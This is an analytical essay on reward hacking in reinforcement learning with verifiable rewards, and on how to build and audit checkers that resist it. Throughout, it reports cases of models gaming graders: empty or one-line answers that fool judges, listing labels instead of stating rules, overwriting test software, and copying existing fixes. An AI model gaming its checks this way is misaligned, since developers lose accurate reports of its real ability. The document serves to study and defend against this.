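The other judge, from the Qwen team, scored a solution by its worst step. It resisted the researchers' direct search for strings of words that would raise its scores. But within 100 training steps, the policy was getting a perfect reward from it with 0% accuracy. The policy wrote one sentence announcing a step-by-step solution and then stopped. That sentence contained no mistake, so the judge had no bad step to penalize.

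This was a hard test for both judges because the policy could solve almost none of the problems, so it could earn little reward except by exploiting the judges' errors. A stronger policy or easier problems might have produced a less extreme result.

Rubrics also divide a judgment into parts. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a model on medical and science questions using rubric scores from a language-model judge. Every 25 steps, they had three stronger models check whether the answers met the criteria for which the trained model had newly earned credit. With a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, the share of new credit that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science questions. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't trend upward.

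The three models could also be wrong, but results on a separate medical benchmark were similar. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450, while the policy trained with the stronger judge kept improving.

The judges made three kinds of mistakes, in roughly equal shares. They gave credit for meeting only part of a criterion, for something the answer only implied, or for mentioning the right topic without making the required point. These shares hardly changed during training. The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the stronger one, but in nearly the same proportions.

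A policy can take hundreds of steps to start exploiting a checker's weakness. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in a rubric judge. According to Gupta and Joshi, the policy began to exploit six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. A 200-step trial run could make several of these judges look safe.

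The usual way to detect the problem is to score some attempts with a second, more trusted judge throughout training and track the gap between the two judges' scores. *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which tries to reduce gaming by leaving out criteria at random, explains why the change in this gap matters more than its size. A training judge that is always a little too generous produces a constant gap. If the gap widens, the policy is moving toward answers that only the training judge scores highly.

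### Shortcuts in logic and software

A checker can be exploitable even if it doesn't contain a language model. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains and asked for a rule that explained which ones went east, such as "a train goes east if it has a red car." The checker applied the rule to the trains and compared the results with the correct labels. An answer that only lists the eastbound trains by name passes this check without explaining anything.

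GPT-5 nano did this on 184 of the 250 hardest tasks. GPT-5 mini did it on 59 when set to reason at length, and GPT-5 on one. Across all models, 458 shortcuts were in the harder half of the difficulty levels and 40 in the easier half, as expected if models take more shortcuts when they rarely succeed without them. More reasoning also led to more shortcuts. GPT-5 mini took none on its lowest reasoning setting, 32 on the middle one and more than 80 on the highest.

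Helff and colleagues found no shortcuts in models that hadn't been through RLVR, and concluded that RLVR causes shortcuts. Their comparison between models is weak evidence for this, because they had to guess how OpenAI trained its models and because two of the three openly documented RLVR models took no shortcuts either. The third, OLMo-3.1 32B, had received more RLVR than its predecessor and took 13.

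Their training experiment is more convincing. They trained two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model that differed only in the checker. One copy learned from the original checker, and the other from a checker that renamed all the trains before applying the rule. A real rule about red cars still works after the renaming, but a list of the old names doesn't. With the original checker, the two scores began to separate around step 250, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points out of 10. With the renaming checker, the gap stayed near zero.

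The checker never tested whether the rule was general. This gap in coverage made no visible difference for 250 steps, but then the model began to exploit it.

Coding agents have more ways to exploit a checker because they can run commands and explore their environment. Before training, the Qwen team removed some of these opportunities, for instance by deleting later changes from a repository's history and cutting off internet access where a task didn't need it. *The Verification Horizon* reports that agents passed in 60.0% of attempts overall. They passed in 72.3% of the attempts where they got hold of an existing solution, which made up 4.3% of the total, but in only 41.5% of those where they interfered with the testing software.

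The team takes the low pass rate as a sign that the precautions had removed much of the reward for interfering. That may be right, but agents might also interfere mainly on tasks they're already failing, which would keep the pass rate low even if interfering helped.

To deal with the remaining shortcuts, the team added a monitor that checked the record of each training attempt for known kinds of shortcuts and reduced the reward if it found one. Between rounds of training, an AI reviewer studied recent attempts and added new kinds of shortcuts to the monitor's list. The table shows the average results on three software benchmarks.

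| Share of attempts | Trained without the monitor | Trained with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the tests, no shortcut detected | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Pass the tests, shortcut detected | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| Pass the tests, total | 68.79% | 61.09% |

An ordinary benchmark would report the totals, which are the sums of the other two rows. By that standard, the monitor made the model almost 8 points worse.

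The 20-point gain in clean passes probably overstates how much the monitor improved the model's honest ability. The model without the monitor had a clean pass rate of 40.22%, but it might have been able to write some of the fixes it looked up. The monitor also determines which passes are clean, and a shortcut that isn't on its list counts as honest work, so the real exploit rate could be higher than 0.56%. Still, the drop from 28.57% is large, and the unmonitored model's clean score fell sharply late in training, which is hard to explain if the shortcuts were harmless.

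### What earlier theory says

Researchers knew about this problem before RLVR, when most rewards came from models trained to predict human preferences. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured it by letting a large reward model stand in for human judgment and training policies against smaller imitations of it. As training went on, the imitation's score kept rising, while the large model's score rose and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve was close to

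R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

where R is the true reward, d is a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point (the square root of the KL divergence), and α and β depend on the reward model. The true reward peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1). With α = 1 and β = 0.4, for example, it peaks at a distance of 4.5 and is back to zero at 12.2. Larger reward models had a smaller β, which puts the peak later and higher.

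If a proxy score is the true reward plus independent noise, and the reward and noise are both normally distributed, then selecting for a higher proxy score always raises the expected true reward, but by less than the proxy score rises. If the reward and noise have equal variance, the expected true reward rises half as much. The true reward fell in these experiments, so Gao and colleagues conclude that such noise alone couldn't explain the results. Random and systematic errors differ in a similar way in RLVR.

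In their setup, a KL penalty stopped the policy earlier on the same curve and didn't lead to a better one, though they warn that this may depend on the settings. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods that learn from preferences without a separate reward model.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when a proxy is completely safe. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies, π and π′, such that

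J_proxy(π) < J_proxy(π′) and J_true(π) > J_true(π′)

where J is a policy's average reward. In words, some change of policy looks like an improvement and is really a step backward.

Their example is a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point, with a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot either cleans a room or doesn't, this proxy is unhackable, because no choice of rooms scores higher than another on the proxy but has a lower true value. The proxy becomes hackable if the robot can also clean a room with some probability. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time has a proxy score of 0.5 and a true value of 1.5. A robot that cleans only the attic, 60% of the time, has a higher proxy score of 0.6 but a lower true value, also 0.6.

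Skalse and colleagues prove that, when all stochastic policies are allowed, a proxy reward can be unhackable only if it ranks policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards scores every policy the same. Language models sample their words, so they are stochastic policies, and the result looks bad for every imperfect checker. However, useful unhackable proxies do exist for finite sets of policies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects a condition in the finite-set result and proves a similar impossibility for policies trained inside a learned simulator, without the exception for finite sets.

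*The Verification Horizon* cites this work to support its view that reward hacking is inevitable under sustained optimization. The theorem is weaker, because it establishes only that a bad change exists somewhere among all possible policies and leaves open whether training from a given starting point would ever make it. For example, "Let me verify" was an effective exploit, but OLMo's training did not move toward it. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) criticizes the definition on similar grounds as too restrictive, and proposes one based on how well the proxy correlates with the true reward.

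### The opening each kind of checker leaves

Every kind of checker compares an attempt with something, and the openings depend on what that is.

| Checker | What it examines | What can pass without doing the task |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match with an answer key | the final answer | a right answer from a guess, a leak or faulty reasoning |
| Test suite | the program's behavior on chosen inputs | a program that works only on those inputs, a copied solution, or altered tests |
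| Proof checker | whether the proof establishes the formal statement | a valid proof of a statement that doesn't express the intended problem |
| Model as judge | the text of the attempt | text with features the judge associates with good work |
| Judge with a rubric | the text, one criterion at a time | text that touches on every criterion and satisfies few of them |

Exact matching is the hardest kind of checker to exploit, mainly because persuasive wording doesn't affect an equality test. An exact-match checker can still have bugs. Gupta and Joshi mention an audit of a checker that accepted answers off by one whenever the right answer was 10,000 or more. This bug would be hard for a policy to exploit, since getting within one of a number that large usually takes nearly all the work of finding the right answer. Exact matching is easier to exploit when only a few answers are possible. For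 example, guessing on a yes-or-no question earns full reward half the time.

Tests leave more room for exploitation. In another audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, a program searched for flawed fixes to a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks and found one that passed the tests for 28.5% of them. A policy in training may find fewer, since the program was looking for them deliberately. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends running such searches on the checker before any training. It flags checkers that run only the tests the policy can see, or that treat a program's printed output as proof that it works.

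With proof checkers, the exploitable errors are in the formal statements, as in the sorting example, and in the software around the checker. Gupta and Joshi report that an audit of five collections of formal problems found 4,833 possible defects, 398 of them mechanically proven. Some defects made problems trivially true, and others made them impossible to prove. When people write and review the statements, a policy can exploit only the defects it happens to encounter, but a policy that also writes the statements can learn to write ones that are easy to prove.

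Judges are the most exposed to exploitation, since anything in the text might influence them. Gupta and Joshi report that single symbols and stock opening phrases got Llama-3-70B to accept wrong answers 80.6% of the time on average, compared with 6.0% for OpenAI's o1. Size alone doesn't protect a judge. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models on pairs of a good answer and one written to exploit them. The models preferred the good answer in 68% to 84% of pairs. The largest, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several much smaller ones.

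How easily a model can exploit a judge can depend on what the judge sees. When the Qwen team trained a model to build web pages, judges that read the code and looked at screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, and the model's code kept growing. The team then had software click through each page in a browser and showed the judge what happened, so extra code helped only if it changed what the page did. Code length stayed stable, and the pages scored better on held-out tasks.

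People who build training tasks now expect to check a grader for reward hacking over several rounds. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes "many many iterations." Barber and Denain add that models had nonetheless become less likely to cheat over the previous year.

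## Why a cheap checker that can be gamed does not count as verification

Some definitions of a verifiable reward require that a model can't game it. In *2025 LLM Year in Review* (December 2025), Karpathy described RLVR as training against "objective (non-gameable) reward functions" and said this allows much longer optimization than earlier methods did. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (Reddy and Karmakar, 2026) requires a verifier to be sound (its acceptances match the truth), cheap, and robust under optimization (a model trained against it can't systematically earn reward for false claims). A cheap checker that a model can learn to fool isn't a verifier by this standard.

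A checker verifies an attempt if its verdict tracks whether the attempt succeeded. Training moves the policy toward attempts that the checker accepts, whether or not they succeed. If the verdict tracks success only on the attempts that the policy made before training, the checker stops verifying once a developer trains on it.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of about 150 verifiers for robots, says a score only needs to be accurate on average when developers use it to choose demonstrations or rank finished policies. A training reward needs "no exploitable region," because training amounts to a search for inputs that score well.

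### A rule that rewards one word

Suppose a checker accepts any answer that contains the word "therefore." It takes almost no compute, responds instantly and always gives the same answer the same verdict. It can also look informative. If the word appears in 80% of a policy's right answers and 30% of its wrong ones, J is 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, the same as for a checker that randomly rejects 25% of right answers and accepts 25% of wrong ones. If 30% of all the answers are right, then 53% of those containing the word are right, so the checker would help somewhat in choosing from a fixed set of answers.

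Unlike random errors, though, this rule's errors are easy to trigger, since the policy can add "therefore" to any answer, right or wrong. Once every answer contains the word, J is 0. The rule is still as cheap, fast and repeatable as before, but its verdicts now carry no information about whether an answer is right. (The keyword checkers of Egashira and colleagues were less extreme, because they also accepted every right answer.)

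### How a rare exploit takes over

Most real checkers test the task but can also be exploited. Suppose a policy solves the task in 30% of its attempts, fails without exploiting the checker in 69.9%, and exploits the checker in 0.1%. The checker accepts 90% of the correct attempts, none of the ordinary failures and all of the exploits. Its false-positive rate is 0.1/70, or 0.14%, so J (the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate) is about 0.90. Someone who audited 1,000 attempts would find about one exploit.

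A simple model of training multiplies the weight of each behavior by e^(s × its acceptance rate), where s is the amount of optimization so far:

right: 0.3 · e^(0.9s)  honestly wrong: 0.699  exploit: 0.001 · e^s

Dividing each weight by the total gives the shares in the table.

| s | Right | Honestly wrong | Exploit | J | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 69.9% | 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.27 |
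| 5 | 97.0% | 2.5% | 0.5% | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| 8.7 | 99.1% | 0.1% | 0.8% | 0.00 | 0.90 |
| 40 | 84.6% | 0.0% | 15.4% | −0.10 | 0.92 |
| 57 | 50% | 0.0% | 50% | −0.10 | 0.95 |
| 80 | 9.1% | 0.0% | 90.9% | −0.10 | 0.99 |

Accuracy peaks at an s of about 8.7, where J reaches zero. This is consistent with Rad and colleagues' rule that the sign of J sets the direction of learning. Exploits overtake correct work much later, at s = ln(300) / 0.1 ≈ 57, when 0.001 · e^s equals 0.3 · e^(0.9s). By then almost every wrong attempt is an exploit, so the false-positive rate is close to 1 and J is close to 0.9 − 1 = −0.1. The average reward rises the whole time, so a developer who watches only the reward can't tell that accuracy is falling after the peak.

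A KL penalty can stop the process partway. A policy trained on raw scores with this penalty settles at the weights above, with s equal to 1 divided by the penalty's coefficient. With a coefficient of 0.1, this policy would stay near its best, getting 99% of its attempts right, but with a coefficient of 0.01 it would exploit the checker in almost 99% of them.

The exploit takes over here only because the checker rejects a tenth of the correct work. If the checker accepts all correct attempts and all exploits, both grow at the same rate. Exploits stay 300 times rarer than correct work, and the policy ends up 99.7% right. J still falls to zero, because the only wrong attempts left are ones that pass. In Rad and colleagues' fuller model, whichever of the equally rewarded behaviors starts out most common takes over, which would favor correct work even more. So false negatives, which on their own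 mostly slow learning, can also make an exploit earn more reward than correct work.

Equal acceptance rates are not always enough, because an exploit may also be easier to learn. The example assumes the policy can do more of whatever made its right attempts right. On a task where it can't improve, honest work passes 27% of the time and the exploit always passes, so the exploit overtakes honest work at an s of about 9.5 instead of 57. A checker that accepted every right attempt would only delay this to an s of about 10.

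A model can also use an exploit in every attempt without much harm, provided something else rewards correct work. Egashira and colleagues replaced their flawed checkers with a perfect one every tenth step. Runs that would have leveled off then came much closer to normal training, even though the models usually kept using the rewarded trick alongside correct reasoning. Runs that would have collapsed needed the perfect checker every second step.

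### The objection that every checker can be gamed

Taken literally, the requirement would exclude nearly every checker in use. The Qwen team argues that any verifier is only a proxy for what people intend, and that no fixed reward stays effective as policies get stronger. A blog post, *Mitigating Reward Hacking as Institutional Design* (2026), argues that nobody can write down a reward that captures everything we want, so developers settle for a crude test of whether the model reached the right answer. A model passes that test whether it worked out the answer or stole it from another company's answer key.

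Reddy and Karmakar want to score a model's claims against what later happens, for example when someone runs the code or does the experiment. They acknowledge that a policy could still game this checker by attacking the equipment that measures the outcome or by staking its reward only on easy claims. Among existing sources of reward, they give full marks only to formal proof checkers, which are limited to what people can formalize.

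The best reply is to judge a checker by whether a particular policy will learn to game it in a particular amount of training, rather than by whether it can be gamed at all. Manufacturers similarly rate safes by how many minutes they resist a given set of tools, and a safe with a finite rating is still useful.

In one study in Gupta and Joshi's survey, five of ten training runs against an AI judge collapsed, mostly because the policy learned to submit empty answers. Training the judge to reject strings it had wrongly accepted prevented all eight collapses seen across two datasets. A new search still found strings that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 8.75% to 31% of the time. A standard that rejects any checker that can be gamed would therefore rule out both versions, even though only the original caused training runs to collapse.

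### The objection that gameable checkers work

Developers have also trained useful models with checkers that had known loopholes. In EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking*, researchers tried many variations of reinforcement learning with exploitable checkers, and the models learned to hack very slowly, if at all, unless told to look for hacks. In Zhang's experiment, loose tests lowered held-out accuracy only slightly. Plesner and colleagues' *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* takes the same side, although the errors they planted were mostly random flips that a policy can't learn to trigger.

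The three-behavior example is consistent with these results. A developer who stopped training at an s of 8.7 would have an excellent model and no reason to doubt the checker. The example also suggests why prompting made such a difference for EleutherAI, since telling a model to look for exploits makes them more common at the start of training. If exploits start at 1% of attempts instead of 0.1%, they overtake correct work at an s of about 34 instead of 57.

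Earlier training can have a similar effect. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which models could overwrite the software that tested them. Without special preparation, two of eight models learned to do so, and their real performance leveled off. Six other models first learned from transcripts, 1.2% of which contained hacking. Two of them began hacking within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed.

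If a checker works only for a while, the developer still has to decide when to stop training. Reddy and Karmakar trained a small model on Python problems, using a simple learned checker that estimated a program's test score from its surface features. The average score the checker gave rose from 0.44 to 0.62 over 400 steps. The real test score rose to 0.617 and then fell to 0.063, by which point the model was writing degenerate programs about 17 tokens long.

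Some of that fall probably had other causes, because a matching run that used the real tests as its reward also declined, from a peak of 0.687 to 0.460. The final gap between the two runs, about 0.40, is a fairer estimate of the harm from the learned checker, though it comes from one run of each kind.

Reddy and Karmakar could see the decline because they ran the real tests on every attempt, even though those results played no part in the reward. Without the real tests, the run would have looked successful. A gameable checker can therefore be useful, but knowing how long to use it requires a more trustworthy check. The forum post *Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that sufficiently general reward hacking would leave people unable to trust AI behavior wherever they lack good feedback.

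### The objection that a gamed checker still verifies something

When models listed the eastbound trains by name in the puzzles of Helff and colleagues, the labels were correct, and the checker rightly accepted them. A stolen answer can also be correct. One could therefore argue that these checkers do verify something, just not what the developer intended.

That is true, but every rule meets that standard, because every rule verifies whatever it tests for. The word rule verifies with perfect accuracy that an answer contains "therefore," and training will not change that. If that were enough, calling something a verifier would not help a developer decide whether to train on it. The developer needs to know what the checker verifies, which in the train puzzles was the labels and not the rule. For someone who only wanted those particular trains sorted, a list would succeed without exploiting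 anything.

The objection does help a developer choose a repair. A judge that accepts gibberish needs to become more accurate, while the train checker was already accurate and needed a different test. The policy earns full reward in both cases, so the developer can't tell from the training scores alone which repair to make.

### Verification up to a given amount of training

These replies point to a graded definition. A checker verifies a goal, for a given starting policy, up to an amount of optimization S if its verdicts stay accurate enough on the attempts of every policy that training passes through on the way. With J as the measure of accuracy and j as the lowest acceptable value, the condition is

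J(π_s) ≥ j for every s from 0 to S

where π_s is the policy after an amount of optimization s.

The limit depends on how the developer measures accuracy. In the three-behavior example, J stays above zero until s reaches about 8.7, while the share of accepted attempts that are wrong stays within 5% until s reaches about 27. At 8.7, about 99% of accepted attempts are right, yet J is zero because nearly all of the few remaining wrong attempts pass. A developer who only needs a good finished model might use the 5% threshold, but one who plans to keep training should watch J, because accuracy falls after J reaches zero.

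The limit also depends on the starting policy, and a stronger policy can reach it sooner. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain why a set of access rules had allowed or blocked an action. Explanations that cited too many facts could fool one of their checkers. Compared with training on an exact reward, training with this checker lowered the true score by only 0.017 for a weak version of Phi-3.5-mini that started at 0.672, and by 0.087 for a version that started at 0.764.

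Chance also affects how long a checker lasts. Five of the ten runs against the AI judge collapsed, so a developer can at best give the probability that a checker will last for a given amount of training.

The forum post *reporting tasks as reward hackable better than inoculation* proposes keeping a few environments that developers believe are secure "at least against certain classes of hacks." An environment would qualify once models had tried hard to hack it and failed.

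### Whether anyone can measure the limit before training

Reddy and Karmakar propose a measure called Soundness-under-Pressure, which requires no training. The developer draws N attempts from a model and has the checker pick the best one. The measure is

Snd@N = (average true score of the checker's pick) / (average true score of the best attempt)

A perfect checker scores 1 at every N. A larger N is a harder test for the checker, because unusual attempts that it overrates are more likely to appear. On Python problems, a weaker AI judge's score fell from 0.835 at N = 2 to 0.729 at N = 32. A stronger judge's score fell from 0.855 to 0.821, which could be due to chance. Testing two judges on two benchmarks cost tens of dollars.

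This can happen even when the model isn't trying to cheat. When Reddy and Karmakar searched 32 ordinary attempts for the one that the weaker judge most overrated, the judge's score was on average 0.53 too high. Asking a model to write subtly wrong code worked much less well, because most of the code was right.

With a pass-or-fail checker, however, the measure can miss exploits that training would amplify. The checker in the three-behavior example would score above 0.95 at every N, assuming it picks at random among the attempts it accepts. Exploits make up less than 0.4% of the accepted attempts, and drawing more attempts doesn't change that share. Training repeats the selection many times, so the exploit's small advantage compounds, but the measure covers only one round.

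Arunkumar and colleagues tested a more direct audit. In their task, software can compute exactly which facts determined each decision, so every explanation has a known true score. Before training, they measured how often each checker gave the worse of two explanations the higher score, and whether it scored too high or too low on average. One checker tested only whether the cited facts were sufficient to determine the decision. It gave the worse explanation the higher score 21% of the time and scored too high on average, since an explanation that cites every available fact always passes.

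As the audit suggested, the checker's score rose to 0.94 during training while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667, and the model began citing eight facts when only three mattered. Training on the exact reward raised the true score to an average of 0.871. In ten further runs with different models and software, the flawed checker always did some damage, but the loss was smaller, ranging from 0.017 to 0.096 compared with 0.218 in the original experiment. None of the several explanations tested accounted for the difference.

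An audit of this kind can therefore predict the direction of a failure better than its size. The researchers also had two advantages that most developers lack. They knew the exact truth, and they had included padded explanations in their tests, so they were already checking for the trick that the models later learned. Relying on a list of known tricks is risky, since Huang and colleagues' trained judge became better at rejecting gibberish and was then exploited by a policy that wrote gibberish.

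Measurements during training cover attempts that nobody thought to put in an audit. *No Free Checker* suggests scoring the first and last versions of the policy with both the training checker and a panel of checkers that the policy never trained against. The share of the improvement that the panel confirms is

(gain according to the panel) / (gain according to the training checker)

If the training score rises by 0.40 and the panel's score rises by 0.10, a quarter of the gain shows up in the panel's score. But the panel may share the training checker's weaknesses, so a policy that exploits them could raise both scores.

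It also matters when a developer tests whether the evaluator can be gamed. Gupta and Joshi describe runs in which a policy tried to overwrite its evaluator, failed, went back to honest work, and later succeeded in overwriting it. One such model eventually hacked in 99.9% of its attempts. A developer who ended a trial run during the honest phase would have concluded that the evaluator was safe.

In another run, Reddy and Karmakar updated the learned checker every 25 steps using real test results for 10% of recent attempts. This worked fairly well as a repair, with a final test score of 0.397 instead of 0.063. But the size of the checker's errors on those attempts had almost no relation to how much it was overrating the policy at the time (a rank correlation of 0.06 over 15 updates), so it was not the simpler warning signal they had hoped for.

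## What improving one property costs the others

Improving one property of a checker often weakens another. In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen team argues that most existing checkers achieve only two of three properties: scalability, faithfulness (how much of the user's intent the score reflects) and robustness.

| Checker | Scalable | Faithful | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test suite | yes | no, tests cover a thin layer of the intent | relatively |
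| Model as judge | yes | yes | no, a stronger policy exploits it |
| Expert review | no | yes | yes |

Some of these ratings are generous. The team calls tests relatively robust, yet more than a quarter of its own model's attempts passed them using a detected shortcut when there was no monitor. Experts aren't fully consistent either, since the maintainers in METR's study accepted only 68% of the human-written fixes that their projects had already merged.

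Some checkers have all three properties when the goal is narrow. Comparing an answer with a key costs almost nothing, is hard to exploit, and covers the whole goal if the goal is a right final answer. The properties conflict when nobody can write the goal down completely, because checking then requires judgment. So far, judgment good enough to prevent exploitation has been expensive.

Some changes, though, improve one property without weakening the others. When Reflection moved its verifier to a separate runtime, its tasks became harder to hack and the tests covered as much as before. A developer should make changes like that before considering trade-offs.

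### Four checkers for coding work

The Qwen team built four kinds of checker, for tasks whose goals are progressively harder to write down.

The team used tests for bug fixes, which an automated pipeline can produce from changes that programmers made to real projects. Tests take little compute to run but miss part of the intent and leave room for shortcuts, so the team added two models. The first is the judge, which screens each task once before training and averages roughly 25 to 35 turns per vote. The second monitors the record of every training attempt for shortcuts, so the compute it uses grows with the number of attempts.

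The monitor could also penalize legitimate work. In 21% of attempts, the agent searched the repository's history, which might have contained the original fix. These attempts passed slightly less often than average (56.6% against 60.0%), and programmers have many other reasons to read a project's history. A monitor that penalized all such attempts would catch more shortcuts but also reject more good fixes.

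For web pages, the team first tried a judge that read the code, looked at screenshots and worked through a checklist averaging 26 items. Its ranking of eight models correlated well with people's ranking, at 0.81 with one judge model and 0.91 with another. But in 15,698 comparisons between two pages, the judges agreed with people only 34% to 41% of the time. (Random guessing between the two would do better, so ties probably account for many of the disagreements.) The judge model with the higher correlation had the lower agreement on individual pages. GRPO compares attempts at the same task, so agreement on individual pages matters more for training than agreement on how models rank.

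The team's second judge for web pages evaluates what happens when software clicks through each page in a browser. This covers menus, forms and animations that a screenshot can't show, and it removed the reward for padding the code. Because this judge costs more, a model plans all the clicks in advance instead of choosing each one based on the last result, so the judge can't follow up on anything unexpected. When the team used this judge to pick the best of four attempts as training examples, the trained model's score on a human-graded benchmark rose from 78 to 84.

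For everyday programming work, the team used feedback from its users, a group of senior engineers at the company. This feedback is highly faithful because users know what they wanted, but most of it expresses no preference. Excluding opening requests, 76.6% of the engineers' messages were neutral about the previous response, 20.0% were negative and only 3.5% were positive. A model labeled the messages, and the team told it to choose "neutral" when in doubt. That instruction reduces the number of wrong labels, but it also leaves fewer messages labeled as positive or negative.

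The team also couldn't put the same engineer in the same situation eight times, as GRPO would require, so it used Span-KTO, which doesn't need several attempts at the same request. Span-KTO makes responses with positive labels more likely and responses with negative labels less likely. On SWE-bench Verified, the model scored 59.8%, compared with 54.2% after ordinary training on the same conversations. On an internal benchmark, the score rose from 14.8% to 28.1%.

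The labels are coarse because a complaint applies to a whole response, most of which may be good work. In a simpler approach, the team left the negatively labeled responses out of ordinary training, and the average score on three benchmarks fell from 41.8% to 37.2%. Giving those responses 80% of the normal weight instead raised the average to 44.4%.

The Qwen team considers user feedback relatively robust because users judge by whether the result is useful. Its experiment doesn't test this, because the conversations were over before training began, so the policy couldn't learn by trial and error to please users without helping them.

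The fourth checker is an agent that evaluates whole programs written from a description. It turns the description into a checklist, runs its own tests and gives an overall score. This lets it check behavior that no prepared test suite would cover, but it also made mistakes that a test suite can't. It sometimes read the code without running it, repaired the program before grading it, or excused a failed test.

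More detailed instructions fixed some of this. The agent picked the best of up to four programs on 57.9% of tasks with the first version of the prompt and 67.4% with the fourth. A fifth version with still more rules lowered the share to 59.6%. Claude Opus 4.7 reached 70.4% with the fourth version.

### Whether a checker has to change with the policy

The Qwen team concludes that no fixed reward stays effective as the policy improves, because a stronger policy exploits the checker's errors and a checker calibrated on weak attempts may stop distinguishing between good ones. Developers must therefore keep updating the checker.

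The experiments compare a run with a regularly updated monitor to a run with no monitor, so they don't isolate the benefit of updating. A fixed monitor might have done equally well.

Other researchers' results support this conclusion for learned checkers. Reddy and Karmakar's policy ended with a much higher true score when they refreshed its checker every 25 steps. In one study that Gupta and Joshi surveyed, retraining AI judges on strings they had wrongly accepted prevented collapses. But a single repair can also last. Once Helff and colleagues' checker renamed the trains, listing them by name was useless for the rest of the run.

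DeepSeek-R1-Zero trained for 10,400 steps on rewards from fixed rules. As the policy improves, such training runs out of useful problems, but adding harder problems fixes this.

A stronger policy also doesn't always exploit its checker more. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Better checkers during training could be part of the reason. If so, the trend would support the Qwen team's advice.

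To update a checker, someone has to find the new exploits, which requires a more trustworthy check than the one in use. Scores from before and after the update also aren't comparable, so a drop in reward could mean that the policy got worse or that the checker got stricter.

### A larger judge, or the truth some of the time

Plesner and colleagues measured how much less a model improves when a weaker judge supplies its training reward. The judges read a Python program and its tests and predicted which tests would pass, without running anything. Qwen3 8B started with a validation reward of 0.487. Training with executed tests raised its best reward to 0.900, averaged over four runs. Training with a 30-billion-parameter judge raised it to 0.871, and training with a 4-billion-parameter judge raised it to 0.704.

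The larger judge therefore delivered 93% of the improvement from real tests, and the smaller one 53%. Each judge had only one run, and the two differed in the kinds of mistakes they made as well as the number, so the result doesn't give a general price for accuracy. (For these problems, running the tests is the sensible choice anyway. The comparison matters for tasks that have no tests to run.)

A developer can also use a cheap checker for most of the training and the ground-truth check for the rest. As described earlier, Egashira and colleagues found that using the ground-truth check on one step in ten largely repaired runs that would otherwise have leveled off, while preventing a collapse took one step in two. Their runs had 500 steps with 256 attempts each. If a ground-truth check cost $1 and a cheap one $0.001, the verdicts would cost:

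| Ground-truth check used on | Ground-truth verdicts | Total cost of verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| every step | 128,000 | $128,000 |
| one step in two | 64,000 | about $64,100 |
| one step in ten | 12,800 | about $12,900 |

Using the cheap checker for some steps saves less than it appears to. In most of these runs, the policy kept the rewarded trick, and the cheap checker eventually accepted every attempt. After that, the steps that used the cheap checker produced no updates, and the policy learned only from the ground-truth steps. The developer still pays for the attempts in the other steps, so if an attempt costs more than a ground-truth check, it may be better to check every attempt against the ground truth and train for fewer steps.

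Runs that collapse need more frequent correction because the steps without ground truth make the policy worse before they stop changing it. Rewarding "python" makes the policy less likely to do the arithmetic, and using ground truth in one step out of ten only slowed the decline.

### Cascades

A cascade gives every attempt to a cheap checker and sends some of them on to an expensive one. The average cost per attempt is

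c₁ + s · c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are the costs of the cheap and expensive checks and s is the share sent on. With costs of $0.001 and $0.10 and a fifth of attempts sent on, the average is $0.021.

Which attempts the developer should send from the cheap checker to the expensive one depends on which errors they want to remove. Suppose the cheap checker accepts 1% of wrong attempts and rejects 14% of right ones, while the expensive checker accepts 20% of wrong attempts and rejects 10% of right ones. If their errors are independent and 10% of the policy's attempts are right, the cascade behaves as follows.

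| Attempts sent on | Share sent on | False positives | False negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0% | 1% | 14% |
| those the cheap checker rejected | 90.5% | 20.8% | 1.4% |
| those the cheap checker accepted | 9.5% | 0.2% | 22.6% |

Having a second checker review the first one's rejections nearly eliminates false negatives, but a policy can then get a wrong attempt accepted by fooling either checker. In Huang and colleagues' mathematics checker, a retrained judge reviewed the answers that the rules had rejected, and it accepted gibberish that would have failed under the rules alone.

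Rechecking acceptances with a second checker makes the reward harder for the policy to exploit, but it also rejects more correct work, because every attempt must pass both checks. On hard tasks, this requires far fewer second checks than rechecking rejections, since most attempts fail the first check.

Another option is to send on only the attempts about which the cheap checker is unsure. This works well for honest borderline cases and badly for exploits, because a successful exploit can make a judge confident. Random audits avoid that problem. If the developer gives a ground-truth check to a random share r of the accepted attempts, an exploit that always fools the cheap checker earns 1 − r on average. Honest work earns its pass rate, s. The exploit stops paying when

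r > 1 − s

The developer would need to audit just over 10% of acceptances on a task that the policy solves 90% of the time, but over 80% on a task it solves 20% of the time.

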